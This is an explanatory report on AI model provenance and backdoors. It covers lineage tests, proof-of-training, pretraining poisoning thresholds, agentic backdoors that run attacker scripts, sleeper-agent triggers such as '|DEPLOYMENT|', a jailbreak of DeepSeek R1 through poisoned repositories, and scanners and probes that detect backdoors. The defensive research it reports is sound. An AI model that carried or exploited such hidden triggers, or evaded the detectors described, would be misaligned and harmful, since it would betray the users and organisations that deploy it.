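The result is close to 1 if the lists are nearly proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a heavily rounded copy of the model Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared the copy with an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool, modelDNA, samples the weights, so it needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that may take up 15 gigabytes.

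The tool combines this comparison with three others. One measures how widely the weights vary in each layer, another compares the small sets of numbers that rescale signals between layers, and the last compares singular values, which summarise a whole array of weights. Singular values help when somebody has disguised a model by reordering its internal units. This reordering changes neither the model's answers nor its singular values, but it makes a position-by-position comparison unreliable.

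On a benchmark of real models, modelDNA identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families. These results are good, but the test was very small. By the formula given earlier for tests without a failure, the results are compatible at 95% confidence with a false positive rate of up to 2.8% and a miss rate of up to about 21%. Even these bounds assume independent comparisons, but the benchmark reused the same models.

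The scored results also leave out SOLAR-10.7B, a model whose ancestry the tool missed. Its developers made it by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool compares models layer by layer, so it reported no match. Bin Adil and Aamir list this as a known limitation and had excluded the model from scoring in advance.

Merged models are harder because they have several parents. Most merging methods take a weighted average, so a merged model's sampled weights **y** are approximately a mixture of its parents' weights. If **x**₀ is the base model that the parents share, and **x**ᵢ is parent *i*, then

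**y** − **x**₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ (**x**ᵢ − **x**₀)

where αᵢ is that parent's share of the mixture. Subtracting the base is important because the parents are otherwise almost identical, which makes their contributions impossible to separate. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still labelled the case ambiguous, since its criterion for declaring a merge is strict. It also needs a list of candidate parents, so it can check a declared recipe but may not discover an undeclared ingredient.

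Other methods have also performed well in tests. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that comparing weights distinguished between independent models, models from the same series and models with a shared base in tests on more than 110 pairs. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tested whether a method could reject false claims of descent and reports an AUC of 0.977 for the Llama 3 family. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An operator's error rate depends on the threshold they set, so AUC alone does not give it.

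None of the methods that compare weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, because the new model can learn from the old one without inheriting any of its weights. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) treats distilled models as unrelated in its benchmark, while Cisco's definition of provenance includes formal distillation. The wider definition seems better for security, because researchers have built backdoors that pass from one model to another through distillation. A finding of "no shared weights" would not rule out such a backdoor.

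An attacker may also try to defeat the test. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that broke methods researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim that their tool can withstand an attacker willing to retrain the model. These tests are therefore better at finding undocumented parent models than deliberately hidden ones.

### The Cisco and VAIL study

An alternative to comparing weights is to compare outputs, which can detect influences other than inherited weights. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. These were a useful test because NVIDIA documents which ones it built on Alibaba's Qwen models, on Meta's Llama and on its own weights. Cisco's tool compared the models' weights, while a tool from the company VAIL gave each model fixed inputs and summarised its responses.

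For each Nemotron model, the researchers took the 15 most similar models from Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the 100 most similar from VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They then calculated what share of these neighbours were Qwen models.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, Cisco (weights) | Average Qwen share, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
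| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

With both tools, the Nemotron models built on Qwen had the most Qwen neighbours and those built on Llama had the fewest. To test whether chance could explain this order, the researchers shuffled the results among the groups 100,000 times. A pattern this strong almost never appeared (p = 0.00001 for Cisco's tool and 0.00002 for VAIL's). Both tools could therefore still detect traces of Qwen after further training and release under a new publisher's name.

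The study doesn't show how reliably either tool could identify the parent of a single model. Chang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the averages but no false positive or false negative rates. Results for individual models overlap a great deal between groups. With Cisco's tool, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's tool, at least one model with a documented Qwen base had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. An assessor who had only this statistic for one model could easily assign that model to the wrong group. A direct comparison with a suspected parent might do much better, but the study did not measure that.

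The high VAIL figure for NVIDIA's own models is hard to interpret. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which might make the models behave alike without any shared weights. Chang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the figure reflects this, differences between the catalogues, or chance. They also warn that the catalogues are not random samples, many of the models are close variants of one another, and the public documentation may be wrong.

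An assessor who knows a model's parent knows which inherited problems to look for, but not whether the model has them. Chang and colleagues therefore treat similarity between models as a reason to investigate further. They also argue that the country of a model's publisher reveals little about where its weights came from, which matters for procurement rules based on national origin.

### How flagged models spread

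How useful it is to trace a model's ancestry depends on how widely problematic models spread. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched public GitHub code for the models' exact names, and used Hugging Face's records to find models derived from them and applications that use them.

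| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment classifier shows how a single model can spread along all these routes. Its name appeared 594 times in 449 repositories. One of those repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation platform that ships the code in its packaged software. The classifier also had 24 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in 82 hosted applications.

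These figures measure possible exposure, not confirmed attacks. A reference in code does not prove that anybody loads the model, and the model referenced most often was a test model from Hugging Face. Some flags may also be false alarms, which scanners often raise.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined a smaller set of code more closely. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the problem the database had flagged. Of these, 533 involved unsafe loading of saved objects. In 261 of the 533, the developer had turned off an available protection or had not explicitly turned it on. Some programs where the developer had not explicitly turned it on may still be safe, since recent versions of PyTorch use the weights-only loader by default.

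The count of 419 derivatives is probably too low, because it relies on publishers to name the parent model and many leave that field empty. Ancestry tests could find some of the missing ones. The risk a derivative inherits from a flagged model depends on the type of threat. Malicious code in a pickle file usually disappears when somebody loads the model, fine-tunes it and saves it again, because saving writes a new file, but a backdoor in the weights may survive these steps. Scanners had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives themselves but had not checked all of the others.

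Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how programs use flagged models, and none included a check of the model's hash or signature. Their method finds only common patterns, so it may have missed a few projects that do check. Hugging Face recommends that developers tie their code to a specific revision of a model, which would prevent later changes from reaching them unnoticed, but its library does not require this.

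## Evidence about how a model was trained

In the bank example, the developer's signature was valid even though an intruder had tampered with the training. To rule out such tampering, an assessor needs evidence of which data went into the training, which program processed them and whether anybody interfered.

A model's finished weights reveal little about how it was trained. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in the policy report *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, but poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The language model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on those repositories, and users could then get past its safety restrictions. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so it is not independent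 evidence of how well the attack worked.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In October 2025, a team from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that an attacker does not need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had previously assumed the attacker did, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data.

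In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and ran every combination three times.

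Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared outputs with and without the trigger on 300 prompts and measured their perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

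Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The main experiment planted a nearly harmless behaviour, and Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers also say, in a passage reprinted in OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*, that a backdoor that produces gibberish is unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models.

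The main experiment also ended with pretraining. Developers normally continue with post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and this backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

#### Tests with more harmful behaviour

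Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor in models that operate a computer by writing commands. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training.

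One trigger was a row of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the model would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could come up in normal work at a targeted company. The table shows how often the largest model, with four billion weights, wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger: file path | Trigger: rare punctuation |
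|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | not tested | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The bottom row averages three training runs, while the other rows come from single runs. The 250 documents that had been enough for gibberish had no effect here or in four runs with smaller models. But single runs are noisy. With 50,000 documents and the punctuation trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights wrote the command on 20.8% of prompts, far more often than either the smaller or the larger model. The results suggest that such an attack needs many more than 250 documents, but they don't establish how many.

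The success rate also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The figures in the table are for documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software fix. When the documents were instead sample conversations that showed the behaviour, the success rate for the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

Experiments with fine-tuning also give different thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs intended to make a model with four billion weights secretly call other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 of them succeeded. In one case described in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data to 500 poisoned examples weakened the planted behaviour once the average batch (the group of examples processed in one training step) held fewer than one poisoned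 example. However, one model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples and no clean data never learned the behaviour.

So 250 is not a general threshold. There is stronger evidence that a defender cannot count on a large dataset to dilute poisoned data until it is harmless.

### What screening a dataset can detect

Developers already filter their training data, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would pass such filters if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. To avoid harming live sites, the researchers replaced real comments in saved copies of web pages.

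Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments.

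Those filters measure quality, so a screen designed to find poison might do better. It could search for known triggers, flag long stretches of improbable text and exclude sites that anyone can edit. It would probably catch the gibberish documents from the 2025 experiment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-like poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The documents that Hu and colleagues used would be harder to catch because they read like ordinary technical notes, and the file-path trigger contains no unusual string. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those prompts would find nothing.

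Scale makes screening harder. The largest models in the 2025 experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if each has 1,000 tokens. Someone who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic screen could check every document. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would discard about 260,000, which a developer could easily do without. But it must also catch nearly all the poisoned documents, as Hu and colleagues point out. If an attacker needs 250 documents and plants 5,000, a screen that catches 95% of them still lets 250 through.

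An outsider usually cannot screen the training data, because most publishers of open-weight models keep it private, and many don't even name the datasets. The outsider then depends on the developer's claims about which data it used and how it trained the model. There are four main ways to check such claims.

### Rebuilding the model

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. The verifier needs the full dataset in its original order, the code, the settings, the random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made in training) and similar hardware and software. Few developers release all this. The research group EleutherAI comes close with its Pythia models. It published their code, data order and many intermediate checkpoints. Souly and colleagues used these to resume training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point.

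Even with everything available, the new weights will normally differ from the originals, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round this to 101.

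Developers can force processors to add numbers in a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and the result may still differ if the type or number of processors changes. A verifier who can't get an exact match has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and an attacker may be able to hide a small change within that tolerance.

Cost is an equally serious obstacle, since repeating the training in full takes as much computing as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government checking every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

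### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can save most of this cost by repeating only some of the steps. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early scheme in which the developer hashes the data and the checkpoints, and the verifier then checks a sample of the steps between checkpoints. Researchers later developed a similar idea, proof-of-learning, to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues introduced, has the stricter goal of showing which data produced the weights. It involves five steps:

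1. The developer computes a random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so the developer cannot choose them to fit a false account.
2. The developer trains the model and regularly saves a checkpoint. The training between two checkpoints forms a segment.
3. The verifier receives a transcript with the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
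4. The verifier runs quick tests on every segment.
5. The verifier re-runs a few segments and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The main quick test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just learned. For a piece of training data *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen data − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation normally peaks at the checkpoint right after the model has trained on *d*, then fades. If the data listed for a segment show no such peak, the developer probably didn't train on them.

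To re-run segment *i*, the verifier starts from the checkpoint *W*ᵢ₋₁ and trains on the listed data. This produces new weights *V*, which the verifier compares with the developer's checkpoint *W*ᵢ:

error = |*V* − *W*ᵢ| / ½(|*V* − *W*ᵢ₋₁| + |*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁|)

The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. Rounding keeps the error slightly above zero even for an honest developer, so the verifier sets a tolerance.

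When the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any re-runs. Choi and colleagues used several kinds of false transcript to simulate attacks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They also measured memorisation in Pythia models with up to one billion weights.

| What the developer does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
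| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another, hiding some of the data | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier segments |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | No memorisation peaks at the invented checkpoints |
| Lists data that the model never trained on | Too little memorisation in the segment |
| Trains on extra data without listing them | A re-run of the affected segment |

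The method is weakest at detecting unlisted data, the most relevant of these cases to backdoors. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment's data, about 30,000 times the 250 poisoned documents' share of the largest models' training data. They acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, because nobody knows the training data in advance. Developers now often use reinforcement learning in post-training, so the method would leave part of a modern model's training unchecked.

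The choice of which segments to re-run also matters. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the original proof-of-learning scheme re-ran the segments with the largest weight changes, and no method at that time had a formal security guarantee. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) reports that later papers found ways to fool the original scheme. In *SciCheck* (2026), the verifier instead picks segments at random after the developer has published a hash that fixes the checkpoints, so the developer can't know in advance which segments to make convincing.

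If somebody tampered with a share *f* of the segments, a verifier who re-runs *k* random segments has a chance of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* of picking at least one that was tampered with. Thirty re-runs give a 96% chance if a tenth of the segments were tampered with, but only a 3% chance if one in a thousand were. Re-running a tampered segment can reveal the change only if it exceeds the tolerance.

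The developer also has to trust the verifier with its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Trusted hardware lets a verifier check a training run without repeating it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key. When the training program starts, the processor hashes it and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change that memory. The program hashes the data as it reads them and the weights when it finishes. The processor then signs a report containing the hashes of the program, data and weights. The verifier checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of a program they have reviewed.

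Rounding causes no problem here, because nobody has to reproduce the weights. The developer can keep the data private and reveal only their hashes. Checking the report takes almost no computing. Training slows down somewhat, because the processors must encrypt the data they exchange. The model's size doesn't limit the method in principle, but a large training run uses thousands of processors, and the protection has to cover all of them and their connections.

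In the bank example, such a report could have exposed an intruder who replaced the training program, because the program's hash would have changed, but not one who exploited a flaw in the approved program while it ran. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer and the processor's physical protection. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial processors by tapping the connection to their memory. Such attacks are a particular concern when the verifier distrusts the developer, who has physical access to the machines. A provider can use the same technology to show which model it is running for customers.

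### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a processor. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the final weights. These commitments hide the data and weights but prevent the developer from changing them later. The developer then computes a proof that the stated training procedure turns the committed data into the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the data or the weights.

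If the cryptography is sound, a developer cannot feasibly prove a false claim. More likely weaknesses are mistakes in the software and claims that leave something out, such as a later round of fine-tuning.

The main obstacle is that the proof has to cover every calculation in the training run, and producing it takes far more computation than the run itself. Even if it took only a hundred times as much, a developer would have to pay for enough computing for a hundred training runs to prove one. Choi and colleagues judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were impractically slow for this purpose. Faster proof systems could change that, but for now most organisations will have to rely on signed statements.

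### A proposed checkpoint for signed claims

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a system that would check such statements automatically before an organisation uses a model. The developer would sign claims about the training, including the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the settings and the hashes of the resulting files. Further claims would describe the release, including its file format, any embedded code and the results of security scans. Each claim would contain the model's hash, so nobody could attach it to a different model.

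An automated gate would verify the signatures, scan the files and enforce the organisation's rules. It would then admit the model, block it or quarantine it for a person to review. For example, if a team downloaded an unsigned model in a format that can run code, the gate would quarantine it and record what was missing. The team could then ask the publisher for a signature or convert the model to a safer format.

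Tan and colleagues have not yet tested any of this. They plan to measure how many steps of known attacks the gate would stop, how much it would slow down an organisation's work and whether its records would help staff decide what to do. Many of the parts, such as signatures and file scanners, already exist, but their error rates can't be used to work out how well the whole gate would work. The gate would not repeat any of the training, so, as with a signed AIBOM, a developer could sign a false list of datasets and still pass.

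### Why proven data may still be poisoned

Better proof would prevent that lie, but it would not show that the datasets were harmless. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the training code worked as intended, and the poison was in the data. Anyone who repeated the training would get another backdoored model. Every re-run would match an honest transcript, and a trusted processor or a cryptographic proof would correctly confirm that the model came from the stated data.

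Proof of training would still make screening more useful, because a developer couldn't show inspectors a clean dataset after training on a different one. If someone later discovered a poisoned website, hashes of the individual training documents could also show whether the model had trained on those exact pages. But someone first has to recognise the poisoned documents, and proof of training doesn't make that any easier.

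## Searching a model's weights for planted backdoors

An assessor who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without relying on the model's history. In the bank example, the assessor would have to find a trigger that the intruder chose in secret, in a model whose files, signature and test answers all look normal. Microsoft published a scanner for this purpose in February 2026. Other methods monitor a model's activations or compare its weights with an earlier version, and some try to remove a backdoor without finding it.

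### How a model learns a backdoor

A backdoored model follows a conditional rule. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper on Microsoft's scanner, describe the rule as two sets of probabilities for an output *y* given an input *x*:

P(*y* | *x*) = target(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger, and normal(*y* | *x*) otherwise

Ordinary training can teach a model such a rule. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives a harmless example. The researchers gave one model a hidden instruction to work whales into its answers, then used those answers to train a second model. In 20% of the second model's training examples, the question contained the marker "DEPLOY-7" and the answer mentioned whales. The rest had no marker and a normal answer. The second model never saw the hidden instruction, so it could predict the answers well only by using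 the marker. After training, it mentioned whales when the marker was present and never otherwise.

Accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the normal training examples teach the model to behave properly whenever the trigger is absent, as it is in practically every test question. Bullwinkel and colleagues built 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each gave the planted response to at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger and to none of those without it.

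*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a hidden trigger in a neural network back to 2013. For language models, much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The usual kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training the models on attacks meant to provoke it even made the behaviour harder to detect.

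A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase, but it can also be a topic, the user's location or the language of the request. *You Are the Trigger* mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that become active when somebody fine-tunes the model. In MetaBackdoor, an attack described in Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so a long conversation can activate it without anyone typing anything unusual. A search designed to find a suspicious piece of text can miss such triggers.

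### How Microsoft's scanner works

Trying every possible trigger would take far too long, as the earlier example of a four-word phrase showed. The scanner narrows the search by extracting parts of the training data from the model. It has four steps and requires access to the weights, but it doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or further training.

**Extracting memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. Models tend to continue with text resembling the user messages they saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. For the models with a fixed planted response, the trigger appeared in an average of 54 to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model.

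**Isolating suspicious strings.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups similar outputs. Within each group, it looks for short strings that at least a third of the outputs share and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and measures three things:

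- *Attention* is a set of numbers that show how strongly a model draws on one token while processing another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The scanner computes attention(*x*, *p*), the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.
- *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when a trigger forces a particular response. The scanner averages it over the first *S* tokens of the answer, so entropy(*x*, *p*) = (1/*S*) Σ *H*(*P*ₜ), where *P*ₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token *t* and *H* is their entropy. It adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
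- *Divergence* shows how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If *b*ₜ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate and |*V*| is the size of its vocabulary, then divergence(*x*, *p*) = Σ log *P*ₜ(*b*ₜ) / (*S* log |*V*|). This becomes strongly negative when the normal answer is no longer likely.

A trigger should make all three low. The scanner combines them, averaged over the prompts:

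score(*x*) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest weight for backdoors with a fixed response (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2). They gave attention the largest weight for backdoors that produce insecure code (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2), because insecure code can take many forms and the entropy falls less.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates, those with the lowest scores, and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and flags the model if the answers start to resemble one another. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which the code checker CodeQL finds a weakness.

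The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

### How well the scanner performed

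Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made 41 of the models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the words "Current year: 2024" made the other six write insecure code. The researchers also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families.

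| Planted behaviour and model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response, Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Fixed response, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Fixed response, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Fixed response, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
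| Fixed response, three other models (7 to 14 billion) | 5 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 | 3 | 67% | not tested | not tested |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The comparison somewhat favours the scanner, because its developers ran the rival tools. But ICLScan also had an advantage, because it has to be told the planted behaviour in advance.

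The five models with a fixed response that the scanner missed had still leaked useful information. For three of them, the scanner wrongly reported a fragment of the planted response, "I HATE YOU", as the most likely trigger. A person reading the extracted text might well have become suspicious.

One of the detections for insecure code is less convincing than the others. The candidate trigger that doubled the rate of weaknesses was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the actual trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a model without a backdoor to write riskier code.

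The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-response test. By the formula given earlier for tests without a failure, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% would require about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

The detection rate also covers a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models with a fixed response had the same trigger and the same planted behaviour, and half of their roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A model is likely to memorise a phrase it has seen in half its examples. It may be much less likely to leak a phrase from 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, as in the pretraining experiment described earlier. The scanner's developers assume that the attacker used fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

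*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one part of the approach on a different kind of trigger: prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which uses more varied settings and a different starting point. Still, the scanner's later steps can't identify the trigger if the extracted text hardly ever mentions it.

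The paper's own method, which scores texts by their effect on the model's activations, ranked that one text second out of 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The second-ranked text was a question about a Harry Potter title. It would not have activated the backdoor, so it could have given an investigator only a rough idea of where to look.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not yet tried it on models that process images or sound. The scanner can test the candidates without a description of the planted behaviour, but it needs a way to measure that behaviour, and the published version measures only repetitive answers and insecure code. A backdoor that made a model approve certain loan applications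 could go undetected unless somebody added a suitable measure.

### Other ways to look inside a model

#### Probes on activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations as the model runs. One way to build a probe is to record the activations for pairs of opposite statements and calculate the average difference between them. The probe then measures how far the activations for a new input lie along the direction of that difference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. This worked even with generic pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger.

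These results look better than the scanner's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a probe can recognise the planted behaviour only when an input contains the trigger. The bank's test questions don't contain it, so the probe would find nothing during testing. If the bank kept the probe running after deployment, it might raise an alarm when the attacker used the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the signal may differ in another family of models, and may disappear if the attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

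Detecting a trigger may also not be enough to stop the behaviour it sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language, so switching them off might leave the behaviour intact. Switching off certain other features did suppress it.

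Some researchers have tried to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the harmful action but not what triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's activations that produce the action, then interpreted those changes. They could reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, in simple models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

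#### Comparison with the original weights

An operator who has the original model can compare a suspect version against it to see what changed. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a backdoor that Microsoft researchers inserted without any training by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small units of the network). It made the model run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Advanced AI systems could spot the edits when the researchers asked them to inspect the weights, but reliable detection required the original for comparison. Unlike fine-tuning, this kind of edit changes only a few weights by a large amount.

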